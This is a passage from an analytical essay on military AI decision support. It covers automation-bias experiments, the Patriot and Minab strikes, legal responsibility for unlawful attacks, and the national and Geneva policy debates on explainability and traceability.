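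The result is encouraging for armed forces, but it does not show that military training made the difference. The cadets took the survey three years after the civilians. They were also much better at the task, answering 77% of the practice rounds correctly, compared with 52% for the civilians. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but people who choose West Point may differ from other people in ways it did not capture.

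Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected the AI's correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. This figure probably overstates distrust, because it seems to include trials where a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and the AI gave advice in four rounds out of nine, so there should be about 524 easy trials with AI advice. The analysis has 516, which suggests that it left out almost none of them.

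An Australian experiment found that AI-style labels had no statistically significant effect on decisions to shoot, whether the labels were correct or incorrect. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets short films of a person approaching friendly troops with an object such as a rifle or a camera. The cadets controlled a simulated remote gun and had to decide whether to shoot. Some films labelled the objects, and some of those labels were wrong. The researchers had told the cadets that the labels could be wrong, and the cadets could see the person for themselves. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

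*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closer to real targeting and does test explanations. Its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting system. They were averse to the AI's advice, especially when expected collateral damage was high, and explanations reduced that aversion. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same research more fully. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, and more detailed information eliminated the difference. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias.

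This is important evidence against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a machine recommends. However, closing the gap between trust in software and trust in human officers does not necessarily make people better at rejecting bad targets, and it would be a mistake if the software's recommendations were worse than the officers'. Neither account reports how often participants caught wrong recommendations with and without an explanation. People who know researchers are watching may also take more care than officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets.

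### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The two Patriot shootdowns of allied aircraft in Iraq killed three people. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot had otherwise performed well, with at least eight successes against the nine Iraqi ballistic missiles it engaged. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, or 20,500 for each shootdown, yet the two shootdowns made up 18% of the 11 American Patriot engagements. As with the detector on a mostly civilian road, the share was high because almost everything in the sky was friendly.

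The first shootdown happened before dawn on 23 March, as a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification request and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without the aircrew knowing. The Patriot crew then fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

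The symbol was wrong because the software's criteria for such missiles were very broad. They covered many missiles found worldwide rather than the ones Iraq was known to have, and a descending aircraft could meet them. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little idea of what else was in the air. They also lacked the codes for a second identification method that all coalition aircraft used. The British inquiry found that they had about one minute to decide, and that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited. (An American account puts the decision time at under ten seconds.)

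*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US investigation concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, so the training and procedures matter more than any individual's mistake. The British inquiry found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice at spotting false alarms. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

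Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. The second shootdown, of a US Navy F/A-18, came about a week later. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led an Army study of the incidents, describes it in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before the system fired. Radar interference then made a false ballistic missile appear on the screen. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18.

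The officer either had forgotten or never knew which mode the batteries were in. A perfect explanation of why the software had reported a missile might have led him to doubt the report, but it would not have told him that the system would respond to his order by launching an interceptor.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misidentify aircraft, but that this information did not reach operator training or procedures. It quotes the Army's own inquiry, which criticised the use of "rote drills" at the expense of high-level judgement. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on how the Army bought and developed the software, because nobody tested whether operators could compensate for its weaknesses until it was too late to change the design. Ding also writes that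 many operators and pilots did know about the identification problems. If so, knowing in general that a system makes mistakes may not help a crew much unless they have practised recognising those mistakes.

Too little use of a machine's output can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show the rate of altitude change, so operators had to work it out by comparing successive readings during combat. One engineer had argued for such an indicator years earlier. Displaying the altitude change more clearly might have helped the crew more than an explanation of how the computer worked.

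### Explaining, showing uncertainty and training

Explaining an output, showing its uncertainty and training users on known failures are different remedies for misplaced trust, though people often discuss them as if they were the same. A Patriot display could have explained its output by showing that the object matched the flight profile of an anti-radiation missile and had not answered the identification request. It could have shown uncertainty by estimating the chance that the object was a missile. Or the Army could have trained crews on a known failure by having them practise on cases in which a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder descends towards a battery.

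The explanation would have been faithful, but the crew already knew that the aircraft had not replied. The flight profile would have raised doubts only if they had known how broad the criteria were. People often need this kind of background knowledge to spot an error from an explanation.

Calibrated uncertainty has the best experimental support. A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so about 80 of every 100 recommendations marked "80%" are correct. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people received AI advice first alone and then with an added feature. They followed right advice more and wrong advice less when shown the AI's confidence, but relied on the advice about the same when given detailed explanations. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in 2020 that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust an AI's income predictions, whereas explanations did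 not. But their participants' decisions were no more accurate overall, partly because the participants knew little that the AI did not.

The figure must fit the conditions in which the system is used. A display that applied the 95% from a balanced test to a road with few military vehicles would mislead the commander more than no figure at all. An estimate from exercises full of enemy missiles would have misled a Patriot crew in the same way. People do respond to such signals. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is generally sensible, but in this experiment the description had no connection to whether the advice was correct.

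Training on known failures fits the causes of the Patriot shootdowns best, though there is less direct evidence for it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. Those who experienced some of its failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but some risk remained that they would follow a false diagnosis. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that poor interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

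The Army changed its training after 2003. According to Hawley, trainees now practise with incidents like the shootdowns and learn to question the system's classifications, but he reported in 2017 that training had not become much longer. During a 2006 test of new Patriot software, the project's staff found that crews completed their training events without reaching the required standard and still shot down friendly aircraft far too often in simulations. These findings show that good training is hard to deliver, but not that it is ineffective.

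### How far the results apply to targeting

Most laboratory studies differ from targeting in ways that could change their results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on reliance, found that most used novices and that seven, a third of the total, simulated the AI rather than using a real one. An experienced analyst may notice a nonsensical explanation that an online worker would miss, but expertise might also make people overconfident.

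The rate of errors may matter more. In experiments the AI is often wrong in a quarter or half of trials, so participants soon learn to expect mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A Patriot crew may watch a correct display for weeks before a false missile appears. The general who asked Hawley to investigate described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

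Users in the field may also be unable to check the machine's answer. The Australian cadets could ignore a wrong label because they could see the rifle or camera. The Patriot crew could not see the Tornado, and the best check on their screen was an identification system that had failed. An explanation that points to evidence is useless if nobody can examine that evidence within a minute. It could be much more useful to an analyst who has an hour to study a building that will still be there tomorrow. The case for explanations is therefore stronger for planned strikes than for air defence, though no military experiment described here has compared the two.

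Armed forces could test whether explanations improve crews' judgement by inserting false targets into exercises without warning and giving only some crews explanations or confidence figures. They could then count how many false targets each group approved and how many real ones it missed. According to Hawley, the Defense Science Board recommended something similar for Patriot training after 2003, when it called for confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

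## Responsibility and investigation after an unlawful strike

An unlawful strike can have legal consequences for the people who ordered or carried it out, for their superiors and for the state. How much investigators must find out about the machine depends on whose responsibility they are examining. An individual's guilt depends on what that person knew, but a state can be responsible even if nobody committed a crime.

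### Criminal guilt, command and the state

Individual criminal responsibility requires the most proof. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, people are normally guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge. They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have interpreted the quoted phrase as virtual certainty, so recklessness (consciously taking an unjustified risk) is not enough. An officer who thinks a vehicle is probably a troop carrier but could be a school bus does not know that it is a bus and does not mean to hit one.

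Additional Protocol I has a less demanding mental requirement. Article 85 lists grave breaches, the violations that states must prosecute, and requires the attacker to have acted "wilfully". Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary, people act wilfully if they accept that a result is possible without being certain of it, but not if they are negligent. The judges who tried Galić adopted this reading. Under it, the officer in the example might be guilty. For indiscriminate attacks, however, Article 85 also requires the attacker to know that the civilian harm will be excessive.

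Command responsibility makes superiors answerable for crimes they failed to prevent or punish. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if the commander knew or "should have known" that forces under their effective control were committing or about to commit crimes, and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to stop them or report them for investigation. Negligence can therefore be enough, but only if a subordinate has committed a crime, which software cannot do. If an operator followed a faulty recommendation from the software in good faith, there may be no crime for the superior to answer for, even if the superior was careless in introducing the software.

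State responsibility generally requires no proof of anyone's guilt. A state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations, and Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party responsible for everything members of its armed forces do. The obligation may still contain a standard of care. A claimant alleging a failure to take feasible precautions, for instance, must show that the forces could have done more, but need not show which officer was to blame. Lawyers disagree about whether a state violates the rule of distinction when its forces reasonably but wrongly believe that a school is a barracks.

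National military law can also punish carelessness that falls short of a war crime. For example, an American service member can be convicted of dereliction of duty for neglecting a known duty.

### Whether ignorance of the machine is an excuse

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because nobody can fairly be held responsible for behaviour that nobody could foresee or control. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If they are right, opacity protects commanders from blame, and armed forces have a reason not to examine their tools too closely, since finding faults would make later mistakes harder to excuse.

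One reply is that the fault lies in the earlier decision to rely on a weapon that its user does not understand. Similarly, a driver who goes out at night without headlights cannot excuse hitting a pedestrian by saying he did not see them.

An officer's ignorance can count as fault only if it concerns something specific that the officer could have found out, such as how often the tool is wrong and in what conditions. If any lack of understanding counted, every officer who used a large neural network would be reckless, because nobody can fully explain one. That would include a captain who defends a ship on the open sea with a well-tested gun that relies on such a network.

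Three hypothetical cases show why this matters. In each, a targeting tool mislabels a school bus as a troop carrier, and a different officer approves a strike on it at dusk without any further check.

- Abel has read a test report which says that 98% of the tool's alerts at dusk are correct. The manufacturer left out the trials in which the tool failed.
- Brandt has two written warnings from her own analysts that one in ten vehicles the tool labels as troop carriers at dusk is a bus.
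- Cole received the tool without any documentation and has never asked how often it is wrong.

| Officer | War crime if recklessness is enough? | War crime under Article 30? | State responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abel | No | No | Possibly, if the state could have obtained the missing trials |
| Brandt | Probably | Doubtful for a single strike | Very probably |
| Cole | Only if he suspected the fault | Very unlikely | Probably, because asking was feasible |

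Abel made a mistake that a reasonable commander could have made with the same information. Responsibility may lie with the manufacturer's staff who hid the results and with officials who accepted a summary when they could have demanded the full test records.

Brandt was aware of the risk and took it without trying to reduce it. Article 30 is still an obstacle, because a 10% chance is far from virtual certainty. If she approves *n* such strikes and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one hits a bus is

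$$1 - 0.9^n$$

This is 10% for one strike, 65% for ten and 99.5% for fifty. A prosecutor could argue that by the fiftieth strike she knew her policy would kill civilians, even though she never knew that any particular strike would. However, courts usually try particular attacks, and any commander of a long air campaign would be guilty by the same reasoning, because even careful forces sometimes hit the wrong target. The cumulative figure is better evidence that Brandt accepted the risk than that she had the knowledge Article 30 requires.

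Cole's case is the hardest. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, common-law courts often treat people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they knew it, but only if they already suspected it. If Cole suspected that the tool confused buses with troop carriers and kept quiet so that he could deny knowing, he is almost as culpable as Brandt. If it never occurred to him, he was negligent, which is not enough under Article 30 or for a grave breach.

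Cole may therefore escape a war crimes conviction because he was less curious than Brandt. An armed force can remove this advantage by ordering officers to read and sign a list of a tool's known failures before using it. An officer in Cole's position would then either have known about the buses or have disobeyed an order.

### What investigators need

Investigators can reconstruct most of what happened to the bus if the force has kept five kinds of record:

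- the inputs, meaning the images, signals and database entries the tool used, with the date of each;
- the exact version of the model and its settings, such as the score at which it raises an alert;
- the output, including the score and any warning;
- what the operator's screen displayed, for how long, and which other files the operator opened;
- who approved the strike, when, and under what orders.

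Records of the model's output, the operator's screen and the database can each change an investigation's conclusion about who was responsible. If the model gave a bus a score of 0.55 for being a troop carrier but the screen displayed only "troop carrier", the designers of the screen hid the doubt from the operator. If the database entry was eight years old, investigators should look at the people who maintain the database. With the stored model, investigators can also rerun the case in simulated daylight, or with a different bus, to find out when the tool fails.

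The force should also keep the recommendations that officers rejected. A 98% approval rate could mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody checks its recommendations. Investigators can find out which by comparing the accepted and rejected recommendations with what was actually at each location.

Such records are usually enough to judge a person's guilt, even without knowing why the model produced its output. Suppose engineers establish six months later that the network misclassified the bus as a troop carrier because of its roof rack. That finding would not show what Brandt believed at the time. But an explanation that the tool showed her before she approved the strike is relevant, because it was part of the information she had. If it was convincing, it could count in her favour even if it did not reflect how the network reached its output.

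Knowing why the model failed matters more for preventing another strike like this one. Rerunning the case might show that the tool fails on this bus at dusk, but not whether it fails on every vehicle with a roof rack. An explanation could suggest which vehicles to test next. It could also help reveal that an enemy had tampered with the training data, for example to make the tool misidentify any vehicle with a certain painted mark. Such tampering would affect who was to blame.

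If the tool includes a language model, investigators can ask it why it made the recommendation, but they should not treat the answer as testimony, because the model generates it after the event.

### Shifting the blame, and paying without it

Explanations can also make accountability worse. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in a highly automated system the nearest human may take the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Many accounts blamed the pilots, although long reliance on automation had left them with little practice in handling such a failure.

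Gabriel Lima and colleagues connected this danger to explanations in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022). They argue that people may see a system that gives reasons as deserving blame itself, which obscures the developers' part in its decisions. People may also overestimate how much control those who receive explanations have over the system. The argument is conceptual rather than experimental and concerns patients, but it applies well to a targeting officer. If the log shows that a heat map highlighted the road for four seconds before the officer clicked "approve", an investigator may conclude that the officer should have noticed.

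Investigators can test that conclusion by showing the same screen for four seconds, mixed in with ordinary cases, to 20 trained officers who do not know what happened. If only two notice the problem, the officer's mistake was normal, and the design or the time limit deserves more of the blame. The Patriot inquiries put much of the blame on training, procedures and software, which suggests that investigators can look beyond the operator when they have good records.

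Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should be liable for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when no individual is criminally responsible. In 2022 she extended the idea to all civilian harm in war, including harm from lawful attacks. Under such a scheme, the families of those on the bus would have to prove that the state's strike caused the deaths, but would not have to prove what Abel, Brandt or Cole knew, or explain the network.

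Compensation would help victims far more than an explanation of the software. It would also give states a reason to find faults, since each further mistake would cost them money. But a rich state might prefer to pay and leave the software unchanged. Victims would also need a court or claims body that the state could not ignore. Compensation removes the need to explain the software to victims, but the people who repair it may still need an explanation.

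### The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. UN investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). The Iran Chamber Society's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three strikes on the compound during lessons. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils to an interior prayer room, which the second strike hit directly.

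The missiles were American Tomahawks. According to Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian harm, the United States had not officially admitted causing any such harm as of June, but had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

Most of what is public about the cause comes from officials who spoke to journalists. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭*, summarises an American press report of 19 September. According to these officials, American intelligence had identified the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. According to a Russian translation, ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* had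 also reported in June that the inquiry had found an analyst's unheeded note.

The AI system in question, the Maven Smart System, is made by the American company Palantir and combines intelligence from many sources. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, though many teams worked in parallel and could have prepared targets in advance. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to officials, the Pentagon also used Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons.

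Maven's role in this strike is less clear. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, the retired American general, said he believed a human had made the final decision, but this is not an official finding. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

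A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, 凤凰网 reports. Palantir also says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

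All these statements could be true. The software may have worked as specified and a person may have approved the target, while nobody was assigned to check whether the building was still military. The staff who expected Maven to catch old data would resemble Abel if they had been told in training that it would, and Cole if they had assumed it. They would resemble Brandt only if they had seen the analyst's warning or a similar one. A note in an unconnected system may never have reached them.

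If the reports are right, a faithful explanation of Maven's recommendation might have shown only that the database listed the site as military, without revealing that the listing was wrong. Displaying the date when someone had last checked the site would probably have helped more.

The most official public finding comes from the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran, which in September found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to a Reuters report published by Ynet, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the mission found no evidence that the school had a military use and said that the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Reuters also reports the mission as saying that the Americans relied on insufficiently verified intelligence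 that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, old data were not the only problem. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), on the campaigning site Antiwar.com, quotes a passage in which the mission called the conduct wilful in the sense of reckless.

This finding relies on the broader meaning of "wilfully". President Trump said in June that "nobody" had attacked the school intentionally, but even if that is true, the attack could still have been reckless, as alleged. The United States has taken a narrower view before. In 2015, an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 service members but did not treat the attack as a war crime, because it found that they had not known the building was a hospital.

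Lawyers disagree about the mission's reasoning. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, says the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) criticises the analysis, although its author has no doubt that American forces committed war crimes in this war. The word "indiscriminate" is awkward, since the missiles seem to have hit the building they were aimed at. According to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, the preliminary evidence suggests a direct attack on the school rather than incidental damage from an attack on the nearby base.

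A prosecutor would also need to show what particular people knew. The mission attributes awareness of the risk to "the US", but what one analyst knew in 2019 does not show what the officer who approved the strike in 2026 knew. The case for state responsibility is much stronger. If commercial images had shown a football pitch since 2018, it was very probably feasible to check a fixed building before a planned attack, and that conclusion does not depend on how Maven works.

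An earlier strike that did not involve AI led to payments but no prosecutions. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps to locate the intended target, a different building. The committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor thought it inappropriate to hold the aircrew or senior leaders criminally responsible, because others had given them the wrong information. The United States paid $28 million for the damage to the embassy and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of those killed.

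The Pentagon began an inquiry into the Minab school strike in March under a general from outside Central Command, according to *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is "complex"* (2026). Investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike, but CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and Shalev reports that the UN mission wrote to Washington three times without an answer.

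The public therefore lacks the records that would show what Maven displayed about the site, how old that information was, whether anyone opened another source, and who approved the strike. Human Rights Watch wants the United States to publish the findings and discipline or prosecute those responsible. An article in Lawfare says investigators should also examine whether Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the military's civilian protection work helped make the attack possible. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces do not get AI features that prevent such harm because they rarely ask for them.

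## What governments have written into policy and draft treaty text

Several armed forces have written policies that require their own staff to understand military AI. These set quite different requirements under similar headings, and none of the main policies clearly requires a system to give reasons for each output.

### National and NATO policies

In February 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which is that systems must be "traceable". This principle requires relevant staff to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and its methods, data sources and design documents to be auditable. A targeting tool with excellent design documents might satisfy it without recording what an officer saw before a particular strike.

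Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that trained operators find the interface easy to understand. Tests must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. The 2023 version added that relevant personnel must be able to explain the technologies and data sources. An engineer who can describe a network's design, its training and the origin of its images may well meet that requirement, even if nobody can explain why the network gave a bus a score of 0.93.

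NATO's 2021 AI strategy has a principle called "explainability and traceability", but the principle only requires AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review procedures. The allies kept it when they revised the strategy in 2024.

The British Ministry of Defence published its principle of "understanding" in 2022 and built it into JSP 936, the 2024 directive that Sari and Evans criticised for containing so little about law. The ministry concedes that some machine learning systems are difficult to explain fully, and it accepts an audit of either the system or its outputs if the audit satisfies the people formally responsible. The knowledge it requires of staff is very close to functional understanding. This knowledge varies by role and may include a system's purpose, the conditions it suits and the ways it can fail.

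The United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It calls for design records that defence staff can audit, but does not mention explainability. It also calls for training so that people who use or approve AI understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to judge each situation and resist automation bias.

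| Policy | Central wording | What it mainly requires |
|---|---|---|
| US ethical principles (2020), "traceable" | "appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods" | General understanding and auditable design records |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel" | Predictable behaviour in tests, and staff who can explain the technology and data |
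| NATO strategy (2021), "explainability and traceability" | "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Understanding, supported by review procedures |
| UK JSP 936 (2024), "understanding" | "appropriately understood by relevant individuals" | Functional understanding suited to each role, of systems and their outputs |
| Political Declaration (2023) | "transparent to and auditable by" defence personnel | Auditable design records and trained users |

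The armed vehicle with 300 clean trials in the desert could probably satisfy all five policies if its developer also supplied full design records and a list of known failures, and the army used it only in desert. Most of the policies call for "appropriate" understanding, so each ministry decides how much is enough. Some flexibility is sensible, because a ship's gun at sea needs less explanation than software that nominates people as targets. But this flexibility also means that outsiders can rarely show that a ministry has broken its own policy.

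### American policy in 2026 and the dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. He told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services within 180 days, so that suppliers could not forbid uses that the law allows. He also set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. According to the strategy, the department must accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

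Hegseth's strategy did not repeal the 2020 principles or Directive 3000.09, and their wording on understanding stayed the same. The directive was still in force at the end of February, when OpenAI cited it in an agreement with the department. But both are department policy rather than statute, so the new board could presumably waive parts of them, including the parts on understanding.

Anthropic, whose model Claude the department was already using on classified networks, refused the "any lawful use" terms. It wanted to keep its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February, Dario Amodei defended the second limit by arguing that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. He did not object to partially autonomous weapons, said that fully autonomous ones might prove critical for national defence,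 and offered to work with the department to make AI systems more reliable.

The department replied that it did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but would not let a company decide which lawful uses to allow. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law.

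Amodei's argument concerned reliability, not explainability, so better test results could remove his objection even if nobody could explain the model. A supplier is well placed to set such a limit because it knows how its model fails, but a state can find another supplier. OpenAI's agreement came within about a day of Trump's order. It rules out using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so the limit may shrink if the department relaxes its policy.

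### The Geneva drafts

The only talks that might lead to a treaty on these issues take place in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. From 2024 to 2026 its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) drafted "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one party can block a text.

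The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, recommended that states ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood", through testing, training and guidance. It did not include the words "explainable", "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted all four concepts restored, arguing that adequate understanding depends on them. In July 2026 the GGE's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft report that included all four in paragraph 39(c).

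In 2021 the ICRC had called for a stronger measure, a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. People would have to be able to explain the weapon's effects, but that may not require explaining how a neural network reached each output.

By August 2026 the ICRC was mainly trying to preserve the draft text. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) pairs paragraph 39(c) with paragraph 32, a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. In the ICRC's view, the two paragraphs together put the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. It asked for additions only on other matters, namely a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targeting objects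 that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

### Objections to the four terms

States debated the paragraph on 2 September. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the American delegate objected to any "abstract requirement to understand the weapon system" on the grounds that international humanitarian law contains no such norm. The United States was willing to say that people should be able to understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, but only if the text tied this to the rules on attacks.

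Pakistan argued that the existing rules on attacks cannot work without understanding, although no treaty rule on attacks mentions it. Another paragraph of the draft required people to judge, from a weapon's anticipated effects, whether its use would be lawful. They can do this only if the weapon is predictable, so that they can anticipate its behaviour, and reliable, so that it behaves that way consistently. Pakistan added that nobody can investigate a strike or hold anyone accountable for it without traceability and explainability. The American position is a little awkward because Directive 3000.09 already requires much of this from American weapons. A government that has adopted a standard as policy can't easily argue that the standard is unworkable, though it can consistently refuse to accept it as law.

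Russia, India and the United Arab Emirates complained that the terms had no agreed meaning. India was ready to work with "predictable" and "reliable", but said it did not know what "explainable" and "traceable" would require of weapons designers. This was a reasonable worry, since even supporters of the terms understood them differently. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Britain took "traceable" to mean that people can reconstruct a system's history, its data and the "decision logic" behind its outputs. Britain thought this was so close to "explainable" that it preferred to mention only explainability. Under Britain's definition of "traceable", stored images and scores would not make a neural network traceable, because investigators could replay a decision without learning its logic.

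The next day a speaker from Nottingham University offered the group four definitions, according to the United Nations transcript. Traceability would mean recording, keeping and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Explainability would mean understanding its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance "under foreseeable conditions of use". These definitions would answer India's question but make explainability much less demanding. A truck detector could count as explainable if its users knew what it did on sand, on asphalt and after dusk, even if they did not know why.

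Other states thought the terms were too demanding. The chair had removed "adequate" from the paragraph in August, and Turkey objected that no complex system, including one with a human operator, can guarantee absolute predictability. France supported all four concepts but said that total explainability "may not always be possible or necessary" for weapons that use machine learning. It wanted "adequately" put back, and Australia, Singapore and Japan agreed that the text needed such a qualifier. Their amendment would have made the paragraph's requirements achievable, but it would also have left each state to decide what was adequate, as the national policies do.

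Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security suggested a way to keep the substance if the terms proved unacceptable. They noted that the draft already covered most of it elsewhere. The ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects covered predictability, for example, and the general recommendation on understanding covered explainability. Traceability was the main gap, so they proposed adding an instruction for states to keep records, such as operational logs, to review how a weapon had functioned. Any armed force could comply, however opaque its models. Investigators of a strike like the one on Minab would probably learn more from those records than from a general promise of explainability.

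### What survived

On the morning of 3 September, the chair circulated a revised draft that dropped "explainable". The paragraph now referred to adequately reliable systems and still required them to be predictable and traceable. Britain had wanted to keep "explainable" and remove a term that the chair retained. Chile, Pakistan, Austria and Peru regretted the loss of "explainable". The United States and Israel wanted to delete the whole subparagraph, and Israel singled out "traceable" as a serious concern. With a day left, the chair postponed the question.

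The revised draft also changed the general recommendation so that States would make sure people *can* understand a weapon. The December text had said that the weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects "are understood". According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained that actual understanding is difficult to ensure. The change matters in a case like that of Cole, the officer who never asked how often his tool was wrong. If the manufacturer had written a clear account of the tool's failures and nobody had read it, Cole could have understood the tool, even though he did not. The draft's separate provision on training would cover some of this gap.

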